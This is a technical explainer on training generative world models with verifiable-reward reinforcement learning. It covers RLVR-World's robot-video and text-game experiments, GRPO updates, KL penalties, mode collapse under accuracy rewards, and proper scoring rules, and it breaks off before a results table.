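# Training generative world models with verifiable rewards

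## What are world models and verifiable rewards?

A world model predicts the next state or observation of an environment from past observations and an action. A generative world model outputs that prediction as data, such as a video frame, a description of a room, or the changed contents of a web page. Developers first train such models on recordings. Since 2025, researchers have trained them further with reinforcement learning. A program computes the reward by checking the prediction, for example against the next recorded frame.

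For example, a world model for a robot arm might receive a camera image of the arm in front of a drawer, along with a motor command, and output the image the camera would take a moment later. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) trained such a model on RT-1, a collection of 87,212 recordings of people steering a Google robot through tabletop tasks. Each frame is 256 by 320 pixels, and each command is 13 numbers describing the movement of the arm and base. In the easier version of the task, the model receives the last four frames and commands and outputs one new frame. In the harder version, it receives a single frame and seven commands and outputs seven frames.

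### States, actions and rollouts

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, define a state as a description of an agent's environment at one time step. It may consist of camera images, of the robot's joint positions, or of a compressed numerical code that a network computes from them. An action is what the agent does at that step: a motor command, a mouse click, a typed instruction. The passage from one state to the next under an action is a transition, and a world model approximates the environment's transition probabilities,

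$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action.

The formula describes a probability because one history often allows several futures. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who may wait, cross after the car has passed, or step into its path. The footage up to that moment fits all three. A video also doesn't show the full state of the world. The contents of a closed drawer are hidden, for example, so two different situations can look identical on camera. Giving the model several past frames instead of one recovers some of the missing information.

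To predict further ahead, the model repeatedly uses its own predicted frame as input for the next prediction. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. Errors tend to build up because each wrong frame becomes part of the input for later frames.

The environment does not have to be visual. Wu, Yin and colleagues also trained models of text games, where the state is a structured list of objects and their properties (for example, a dish is dirty), the action is a sentence such as "clean the dish", and the next state is the updated list. Different fields use the term "world model" differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by the fidelity of its frames, while a reinforcement learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance on a task. The paper's core definition is the same as the one above, that a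 world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

The action also distinguishes these models from ordinary video generators. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, an open model from June 2026, learned from nearly a billion images, 400 million videos, and records of how humans and robots moved. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), the movement records set it apart from a regular video generator.

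### What the models are for

World models can be used for planning. In the web agents that Wu, Yin and colleagues built, a language model proposes several possible actions on a page, the world model predicts how the page would change after each, and a third model scores the predicted outcomes against the task. The agent then carries out the action with the best score.

Another use is testing robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions. A trial on real hardware needs a person to reset the scene, watch the attempt and record the result. In a world model, the policy receives a generated frame and chooses an action, the model generates the next frame, and this repeats until the task succeeds or fails. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes judging a world model used this way by the correlation between the success rates it predicts for a set of policies and their real success rates.

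Recent results are high by that measure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983, with the language model GPT-5 judging success from the generated videos. The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policies did not have to react to generated images. *ProWorld* (2026) used a harder test, in which the policy acts on generated camera views and predicted joint positions, and found a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. Both figures come from only a few policies. *ProWorld* also warns that a model which hallucinates successful interactions will inflate the success rate and hide real failures.

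Interactive simulation lets a person or an agent supply new actions while the rollout is running. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced Google DeepMind's Genie 4 on 27 October in *Genie 4* (2026). It generates worlds with sound in real time, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing. The company hopes that agents will learn new skills in such worlds. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, continuous interaction currently lasts a few minutes, and objects and visual details can drift as a simulation continues.

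### Tokens, noise and likelihood

An autoregressive model generates its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. Language models do this with text tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To do the same with video, a model needs a tokeniser, which turns images into discrete codes and back. Its encoder compresses the image into a small grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the index of the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook, so the image becomes a grid of whole numbers. Its decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Motor commands are easier to tokenise. Wu, Yin and colleagues divided the range of each of the 13 numbers into 256 equal bins and used the bin as the token. The current frames and commands then serve as the question, and the next frame's tokens serve as the answer.

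Likelihood training adjusts a model so that it gives the recorded data the highest possible probability. If $q$ is the input made from the state and the action, and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the tokens of the recorded next state, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(o_i \mid q, o_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $o_{<i}$ for the tokens before position $i$. Suppose that the third token of the recorded frame is number 417 and that the model gave it a probability of 0.2. A training step shifts the parameters so that 417 becomes somewhat more probable in that context. The sum has one such term for every token, and in each of them the preceding tokens come from the recording, not from the model's own output.

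Diffusion models, the dominant type in video generation, work by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a clean sample $z_0$ (usually a compressed version of the video) with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon.$$

The index $k$ is the noise level. As $k$ rises, $\bar\alpha_k$ falls towards zero, so almost nothing of the video remains at the highest level. The network receives $z_k$ and the conditions, which in the robot case are the earlier frames and the motor command. It is trained to estimate $\epsilon$, with the squared error as the loss. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each of many steps. Closely related flow models learn a direction from noise to data. Diffusion training optimises a lower bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself, so "likelihood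 training" can serve as a loose name for the first stage of both designs.

### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. In the loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes for language models, the model generates several candidate answers to each question. A verifier, the procedure that computes the reward, returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable.

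Methods that update a model in this way go by the name of policy gradients. They need only the score of each sample. They do not need to know how the score would change if the answer changed slightly, and so the verifier can be almost any program, including one that merely reports pass or fail. The most common variant in this field is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each sample against others drawn for the same input. Training usually includes a KL penalty as well, a term that discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the whole objective as the maximisation of

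$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\right],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The loop can reinforce only outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally, because if every candidate scores zero, the update can't favour any of them. Reinforcement learning therefore normally comes as post-training, after the model has learned from a large body of data. Wu, Yin and colleagues started with a small language model that correctly predicted the next state of a text game only 7% of the time, and they trained it on answers from a larger model before beginning reinforcement learning.

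### Rewards from preferences and rewards from checks

The reward in this loop can come from different sources, and language models have mainly used two. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and the language model was then trained to raise its scores from that network. This second network, called a preference reward model, can score qualities that no program can test, such as helpfulness. But it only approximates human judgement, and a language model that optimises it too hard can get high scores while giving worse answers.

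Alternatively, a program can compute the reward by checking the model's output. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known solution; in programming, it runs the code against tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this method, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to the 2024 report by Lambert and colleagues on Tülu 3, an open family of language models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek brought it wide attention with DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned through RLVR to produce long chains of reasoning and re-examine earlier steps. RLVR has since become the dominant way to post-train reasoning models.

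*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends scoring outputs with a program wherever a task allows it. A program gives the same output the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and isn't swayed by flattery. The guide says such rewards are hard to game only if the program checks for what is actually wanted. It also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

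### The step to world models

Prediction offers a great deal to check. Every recording of a robot contains thousands of questions with their answers attached, since the camera has captured what followed each command. Wu, Yin and colleagues drew the consequence in May 2025 and gave the approach its name, RLVR-World; *RLVR-World* then appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. Their method takes a model that has already gone through likelihood training and samples a group of predictions for the same state and action. A decoder turns the tokens of each prediction back into a frame or a text, $\hat{s}'_i$, and a program compares it with the recorded next state $s'$:

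$$R_i = \pm\, D(\hat{s}'_i, s').$$

Here $D$ measures prediction quality, and the sign is negative when lower values are better. Policy-gradient updates then make predictions with higher rewards more likely.

For text games, the check can be as strict as in mathematics. In the simplest version, the model earns 1 if it exactly predicts the new state, the game's score and whether the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. No generated video will match a recording pixel for pixel, so the robot model receives a graded reward, the negative sum of the average pixel difference and LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference by comparing features that a neural network extracts from the two images. For world models, "verifiable reward" therefore covers more than pass-or-fail tests. It means a reward that a fixed check computes against a recorded outcome, a rule or a known identity, without human preference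 as the target.

A later method called RLIR rewards a video model when a second model can recover, from the generated frames alone, the action the video model was meant to show. *WorldCycle* (2026) uses sequences of actions that cancel out, so the correct final view is known in advance and no recording of it is needed.

### Training the model and training an agent inside it

An older way of combining reinforcement learning with world models is easy to confuse with this one. In it, an agent trains inside a finished world model, as it would in a simulator.

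| | Training the world model | Training an agent inside it |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The world model | The agent's policy |
| Input | Past states and an action | The current state and a goal |
| Output | The next state | An action |
| What earns reward | An accurate prediction | Progress on the task |

Suppose a recording shows an arm knocking a cup off a table. A world model that renders the fall correctly earns a high reward, while an agent whose task was to lift the cup earns nothing for the same events. Google made a similar distinction when it placed its SIMA agent in worlds generated by Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, the model had no information about the agent's goal and simulated only what followed from the agent's actions.

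The word "policy" adds to the confusion. In robotics it means the robot's controller, but in reinforcement learning it means whatever system the training adjusts. When reinforcement learning trains a world model, the world model is the policy, and each token it generates counts as an action. Wu, Yin and colleagues treat the environment as one decision process, with its own actions and rewards, and the token-by-token generation of the next state as another. Their method optimises only the second.

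"Training world models with verifiable rewards" refers to the first column of the table, but the second column still depends on the first. Wu, Luo and colleagues warn that policies trained inside a learned environment can exploit the model's errors, especially when they act in ways the model's training data didn't cover. For example, the generated video may show a gripper lifting a cup it never grasped, and a policy that has learned to rely on this will fail on the real robot.

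## What changes when a metric replaces likelihood?

Likelihood training and reinforcement learning can use the same recordings and still push a world model towards different behaviour. In the notation of the previous section, likelihood training maximises the log-probability of $o$, the tokens of the recorded next state $s'$, given the input $q$ and averaged over the dataset:

$$J_{\text{likelihood}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,s')}\left[\log p_\theta(o \mid q)\right].$$

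Reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward maximises the expected score of predictions that the model generates itself:

$$J_{\text{score}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,s')}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{o}\,\sim\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(\hat{s}', s')\right].$$

Here $\hat{o}$ is a generated token sequence, $\hat{s}'$ is the frame or text it decodes to, and $R$ is the metric. To compute the likelihood, a program feeds the recorded tokens through the model and reads off the probability of each one, without generating any output. The model's probabilities affect the expected score only by determining how often each output is generated.

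### Single tokens and whole predictions

Likelihood treats all wrong tokens alike. If the recorded frame has code 417 at some position, any probability the model puts on code 418 lowers the likelihood by the same amount, whether 418 decodes to a nearly identical patch of table or to a gripper on the wrong side of the cup. A metric computed on the decoded frame scores these two errors differently.

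Likelihood training also scores each token after a correct history, whereas in a rollout the model builds on its own earlier output. If it has drawn the gripper slightly too far left, it must continue from that frame, a situation that never arose in likelihood training. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) calls this problem exposure bias. Sampling whole predictions during training removes it, because the model then learns from the histories it produces.

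A model can increase likelihood by learning behavior that makes its rollouts worse. In the robot videos of Wu and colleagues, about 20% of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before, so a model can predict many tokens correctly by copying. The researchers suspect that this is why their model often generated frozen videos. More likelihood training hardly helped, as another 150,000 steps lowered LPIPS (multiplied by 100) from 14.8 to 14.5, while a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 13.4. Each reinforcement learning step takes more computation because it requires a group of generated videos, so the step counts exaggerate the computation saved.

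### Earlier attempts with text and images

Translation researchers faced the same gap a decade earlier. They trained systems one word at a time but judged them by BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU has no useful gradient, so Ranzato and colleagues used a policy gradient. Starting from random parameters failed, because a vocabulary of around 10,000 words allows too many possible sentences. They instead started with a likelihood-trained model and used the reward to train only the last two or three words of each sentence, then extended this training backwards until it covered the whole sentence.

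Training on the metric raised BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. On news summaries, it raised ROUGE, which also measures word overlap, from 13.01 to 16.22. But the summariser trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the likelihood-trained model.

Google then tried the method at scale. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training on likelihood first, then adding a BLEU-like reward for each sentence in a second stage. The system sampled 15 translations per sentence and subtracted their mean reward from each one's reward, much as GRPO now compares samples within a group. For English to French, the BLEU of eight combined models rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, scoring translations from 0 to 6, gave an average of 4.46 before the second stage and 4.44 after it. With only 500 sentences, that difference is too small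 to show that the translations got worse, but it also gave no evidence that they got better. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

The closest precursor in method came from computer vision. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) trained models by likelihood and then used their evaluation metrics as rewards. One model labels every pixel of an image. It outputs 256 tokens, a separate network decodes these into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and a program compares that picture with the correct labels. The model's score rose from 43.1 to 46.1. The gain was much larger for object detection, where mean average precision, which measures how well a model finds objects and ranks its guesses, rose from 39.2 to 54.3. Pinto and colleagues treated these metrics as the goal for the experiment, but warned that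 in real use the metrics may differ from the actual goal.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in world models. They trained five versions of their video model, each on a different image metric, and each version generally did best on the metric it was trained on.

### Objective mismatch

A world model usually serves some further purpose, such as planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that these systems solve two separate problems. They fit a model by maximising the likelihood of recorded transitions, then choose actions by maximising the task reward that the model predicts. Progress on the first problem does not necessarily help with the second.

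Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states. The researchers then adjusted only the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would make the controller fail without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Likelihood averages over all recorded transitions, so an error confined to a few decisive moments barely affects it.

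Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to transitions near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that path in advance. Three years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still described how best to train the model as an open question.

An image metric can also fail to measure how useful a prediction is. LPIPS averages over the image and ignores the task, so a small error where the gripper meets the cup may increase the LPIPS score less than a wrong shadow on the wall. Conversely, less accurate prediction does not always make an agent much worse at its tasks. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained agents to predict their next observation, in some runs with deliberately mismatched targets. Those targets cut prediction accuracy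 by 15.3% to 61.6%, yet the agents kept much of their improvement on the tasks.

### The best guess and the true odds

Even with a perfect metric, the two objectives disagree whenever the future is uncertain. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer many times, and the camera image and the command are identical each time. The drawer opens in 60% of cases and sticks in the other 40%, because of something inside that the camera can't see. If the model predicts "opens" with probability $p$, its average log-probability is

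$$0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p).$$

If a drawer opens 60% of the time, a model's average log-likelihood is highest when it assigns "opens" a probability of $p = 0.6$. Raising that probability to 0.99 would lower the average from −0.67 to −1.85, because the large loss when the drawer sticks outweighs the small gain when it opens.

Now give the model a reward of 1 when its sampled prediction matches the recording and 0 otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

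$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p.$$

At the true odds, this equals 0.52. But the formula increases linearly with $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 1$, where the model always predicts "opens" and scores 0.60. The model becomes more accurate because it no longer predicts that the drawer sometimes sticks.

Training moves towards this end from any starting split. For example, at 60/40 the average reward is 0.52, and "opens" earns 0.08 more than that while "sticks" earns 0.12 less, so the updates favour "opens". In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace the loss of variety to the objective itself. Outcomes that the model produces more often receive more reinforcement, so extra exploration only delays the collapse.

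Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured a similar shift in an artificial world where they knew the correct odds. They trained small language models on 9 million puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. For locks that change 5% of the time, the correct probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failed attempt and 57% after two. The models chose the hammer with probabilities of 22% and 56%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded winning the game, with no KL penalty, these probabilities were 10% and 77%.

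These models were choosing actions, and the change was an improvement because an agent should commit to the better option. But a world model used as a simulator should make predictions that differ as often as the real outcomes do.

### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty introduced in the previous section holds the model near its reference copy, so it should protect some of the variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard proof that the best distribution under the penalised objective is

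$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward of outcome $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. For the drawer, the reference model gives 60/40 and the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of "opens" against "sticks" become $0.6e^6 : 0.4e^4$, or about 11 to 1. The model predicts "opens" 92% of the time.

The penalty fails to preserve "sticks" because it averages over the model's own outputs, and an outcome that the model no longer produces adds nothing to that average. Dropping "sticks" altogether raises the weighted penalty by at most $0.1 \times \log(1/0.6)$, or 0.05, while accuracy rises by 0.08. The opposite form, forward KL, averages over the reference model's outputs and grows without limit as an outcome disappears. The table shows how often the model predicts "sticks" at the optimum under each form.

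| Penalty weight β | Usual penalty (reverse KL) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 700 million | 2% |

Experiments on language models agree with this. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a heavier reverse KL penalty sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL stayed large, which suggests the models were still dropping answers the reference would have given. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), reverse KL led to a single style of solution and forward KL to several. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even with forward KL, one strategy takes over if its reward advantage is large enough relative to $\beta$, as in the last row of the table.

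Results on mathematics problems may make the penalty look safer than it is for world models. A checker can accept many different solutions to a problem, and Dymetman shows that as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal optimum keeps all of them in the same proportions as the original model. A world model's prediction is instead compared with a recording, which contains only the outcome that occurred that time. Averaged over many recordings, the most common outcome has the highest reward, and with a small $\beta$ it displaces the rest.

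Dymetman also argues that real networks do worse than the ideal even when many answers are correct, because they can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. In an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one candidate model gives valid outputs 93% of the time, in nearly the right proportions. Another reaches 98% by producing mostly one output. A small $\beta$ favours the second model.

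The effect is strongest for rare events. Suppose the drawer sticks in only 1% of cases. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model shows this once in about 1.8 million predictions instead of once in 100. A developer testing a robot policy in such a simulator would almost never see how the policy handles a stuck drawer, and the measured success rate would be too high. These figures describe the end point of training, and a run that stops after a few hundred steps keeps more variety. Still, Wu and colleagues found a sign of narrowing in their video model, which beat the original on a single try but did worse when each model was scored on the best of 100 tries.

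### Squared error and blur

With some metrics, the best-scoring prediction is something that never happens. Say the drawer either slides out 30 centimetres or stays at 0, with the same 60/40 odds. The average, 18 centimetres, has the smallest expected squared error, even though the drawer never stops there. That error is 216, compared with 360 for predicting a fully open drawer.

In an image, the averaging happens separately at each pixel, so the best frame by squared error is a double exposure, with a faint drawer front in both positions. With many possible positions, it becomes a blur. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) states that, in general, models that output one prediction learn the mean of the possible futures under squared error and the median under absolute error. For the drawer, the median is "open", so minimizing absolute error gives the most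 common outcome here.

Wu and colleagues used absolute error together with LPIPS, which is more sensitive to blur. This keeps the frames sharper, but each input still has a single frame that maximizes the reward. A blurred frame or an always-open drawer does achieve the lowest expected error, so producing one is a different failure from reward hacking.

### Scores that keep the odds

Weather forecasters have long used scores that avoid this problem. A scoring rule grades a whole predicted distribution against the outcome that occurred. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the usual definitions, in which a rule is proper if predicting the true distribution achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution does equally well. The log-probability is strictly proper, but the accuracy of a sampled guess is not even proper, as the drawer example shows.

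Small changes to the reward can fix this. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among fixed options, subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave its answer. Suppose the drawer opens 60% of the time and the model predicts "opens" with probability $p$. Then "opens" gets an average reward of $0.6 - p$, and "sticks" gets $0.4 - (1-p)$. Both are zero at $p = 0.6$, so the average update is zero there. The paper shows that training on this reward optimizes the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule based on squared differences between probabilities. In all three runs, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than after supervised training, while accuracy was about the same.

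Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward by how often the outcome appears in the sampled group. At the optimum, outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards, which restores the drawer's 60/40 split. On a test grid with four equally good targets, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the modified version found all four. But the method has to count how often each outcome occurs, which is easy for "opens" and "sticks" but hard for videos because no two are identical.

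The energy score needs only a distance between predictions. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) describes it as a combination of two terms,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - y\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X - X'\|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent predictions, $y$ is the recorded outcome, and lower is better. The first term alone is lowest for a single repeated guess. The second gives credit for spread. If the two drawer outcomes lie a distance of 1 apart, the expected score is 0.40 for always predicting "opens" and 0.24 at 60/40, its minimum. The choice of distance matters: with squared distance in both terms, the formula checks only whether the average prediction is right.

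A program can estimate this score from as few as two samples, including on the model's own rollouts, so training on it could address exposure bias without reducing variety. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) trains simulators of chaotic systems this way, averaging the score over a window of future steps. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) uses it for traffic simulation, partly because likelihood would require a reliable probability density over whole trajectories. Both papers deal with numerical states, for which distance is more naturally defined than for video frames.

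A world model can also state probabilities explicitly in its output. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how other parties will respond in negotiations and similar exchanges. For each proposed action, the model lists several possible responses with their probabilities and consequences. To obtain the correct answer, the team restarted a simulated conversation from the same point 50 times and counted the responses. The GRPO reward depends partly on how closely the predicted probabilities match those counts, and partly on whether the model identified the responses and estimated their consequences correctly.

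Using the model's stated probabilities, rather than only the likeliest response, changed decisions. In the paper's illustration, a buyer accepts a price of \$90 with probability 0.6 and a price of \$80 with probability 0.9. A seller who considers only the likeliest response expects acceptance at either price and asks for \$90. Counting the chance of refusal, however, asking for \$90 brings in \$54 on average, while asking for \$80 brings in \$72. In a simulated market, agents acting for customers achieved an average utility of 272.82 with the full predictions and 243.85 when Pham and colleagues kept only the likeliest response.

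All the participants were language models, so each moment could be replayed. A robot recording contains only one continuation of each moment, and nobody can restore the drawer and its hidden contents to exactly the same state 50 times for every frame. Even with 50 repetitions, a response that occurs once in 200 conversations would be absent from more than three-quarters of the target distributions.

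## How does the update work on a model that predicts tokens?

In RLVR-World, Wu and colleagues generate a group of continuations for each moment and score them against the one that was recorded. The update rule, GRPO, comes from language models and works here because the video model also outputs a sequence of tokens.

### From recording to reward

In the easier task, the model predicts one frame from the previous four. The tokeniser divides each frame into a 16 by 20 grid and gives each cell one of 4,375 codes, so a frame becomes 320 tokens. Each motor command adds 13 tokens, so four frames and four commands make 1,332 tokens. The predicted frame and two marker tokens bring the sequence to 1,654.

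Seven predicted frames at this rate would make the sequence very long, so the harder task uses a different tokeniser. It encodes one earlier frame, which shows the room and the table, in 1,280 tokens. Each frame after that takes only 80, because most of the scene stays the same, so the model's answer is 560 tokens long. A transformer, the standard design for language models, predicts these tokens. It has 138 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

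To generate an answer, the model draws one token at a time from its 100 likeliest candidates. After each complete frame, the program inserts the next recorded motor command and the model continues with the next frame. The decoder then turns the tokens into pixels, and a program computes the reward:

$$R = -\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{t+7}\left[L_1(\hat{s}_\tau, s_\tau) + \mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{s}_\tau, s_\tau)\right].$$

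Here $\hat{s}_\tau$ is the generated frame at step $\tau$, $s_\tau$ is the recorded one, and $L_1$ is the average absolute difference between their pixels. A perfect copy of the recording scores 0, and any other video scores below 0.

### Comparing the members of a group

A reward of −0.30 means little by itself. It could be excellent for a scene with a fast-moving arm and poor for one in which nothing happens. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older policy-gradient method, handles this by training another network to estimate how much reward to expect. That network is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it and compares each sample with others generated from the same input. For a group of $G$ samples with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of sample $i$ is

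$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose that the model generates four versions of the same frame. Their mean reward is −0.28 and their standard deviation is about 0.045.

| Video | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.26 | +0.02 | +0.45 |
| 3 | −0.34 | −0.06 | −1.34 |
| 4 | −0.22 | +0.06 | +1.34 |

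The update makes the tokens of videos 2 and 4 more probable and those of videos 1 and 3 less probable. All four rewards are negative, but the update depends only on the differences between them.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of those differences. If the rewards were −0.2802, −0.2798, −0.2806 and −0.2794, the four videos would be almost equally good, yet they would receive the same advantages as in the table. The division can therefore turn meaningless differences into full-sized updates. If all four rewards were identical, the model would learn nothing from the group.

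The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per input than other methods, because it computes a sample's advantage only by comparing it with the others in its group. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO asymptotically performs as well as a policy gradient that knows the expected reward exactly. With only a few samples, the group mean is a rough estimate of that reward. Wu and colleagues used groups of 16 for their main results and found that larger groups learned faster and reached a better final score.

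### The clipped update

Generating videos is slow, so it pays to use each batch for more than one update. Wu and colleagues split every batch into four parts and update the model after each. By the second part, the model has already changed from the version that generated the videos. GRPO tracks this change with a ratio for every token,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})},$$

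where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of video $i$, $q$ is the input, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the video and $p_\theta$ is the current one. For each token, the objective is

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}.$$

Training maximises the average of this quantity over the tokens of each video, and then over the videos in the group.

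The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, if a token from video 4 had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it, raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. Beyond 0.12 the clipped term is constant, so the token no longer affects the update. A token from video 3 with the same initial probability stops affecting the update once its probability has fallen to 0.08. But if an update has made the video 3 token more probable, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the model can still learn to lower that probability.

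The last term is the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the usual estimate for it, which for a single token is

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - 1,$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's probability under the reference model, here the video model before reinforcement learning. The estimate is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If a token has gone from 0.10 to 0.20, it is about 0.19.

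In the robot experiment, $\beta$ is only 0.001, so this penalty subtracts about 0.0002 from an objective whose other term is around 1. The gradient shows the same imbalance. *DeepSeekMath* derives it for the simple case in which the model has not yet changed since generating the samples. Each token then contributes

$$\left[A_i + \beta\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta}-1\right)\right]\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

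to the gradient, with the same averaging over tokens and videos. The bracket is the weight with which the update raises or lowers the token's probability. For a token of video 4 that has doubled in probability, the weight is 1.34 minus 0.0005. With so weak a penalty, the short training run probably did more to keep the model near its starting point.

Every token in a video receives the same advantage. If video 4 shows the gripper in the right place but a shadow in the wrong place, the update reinforces both. Training distinguishes between them only over many groups, because correct gripper tokens appear in good videos more often than wrong shadow tokens do.

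### What the update leaves alone

The formula differentiates only the log-probabilities of tokens. The reward is a plain number in the formula, so the decoder and the metric do not need to be differentiable.

For the robot videos, the decoder and both parts of the reward are differentiable, but the model must pick one code from a list before the decoder runs, and ordinary gradient training can't pass through that choice. There is no code halfway between 417 and 418, so the choice has no gradient. A policy gradient avoids this problem by adjusting the probability of each choice.

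Wu and colleagues freeze the tokeniser, including its decoder, during reinforcement learning. The transformer has learned what each token looks like after decoding. If the decoder changed at the same time, the same tokens would produce a different picture and earn a different reward from one step to the next. GRPO also cannot train the decoder, because the decoder makes no random choices whose probabilities the update could raise. Encoding and decoding a frame loses some detail, so with the tokeniser frozen, even a video with the best possible tokens differs slightly from the recording, and training the transformer cannot remove that difference.

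The motor commands are part of the same sequence as the generated frames, but the loss skips their tokens because the program copied them from the recording rather than sampling them from the model. If the loss included them, each good video would make the recorded command more probable in that scene, and the model would learn to predict what the human operator does next. The model needs to learn what happens after any given command.

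### Results on robot videos

Wu and colleagues trained on 99% of the RT-1 recordings and tested on the rest. Reinforcement learning lasted 200 steps. The table shows the results for seven-frame prediction, with LPIPS, mean squared error (MSE) and SSIM multiplied by 100. SSIM measures structural similarity, and higher is better.

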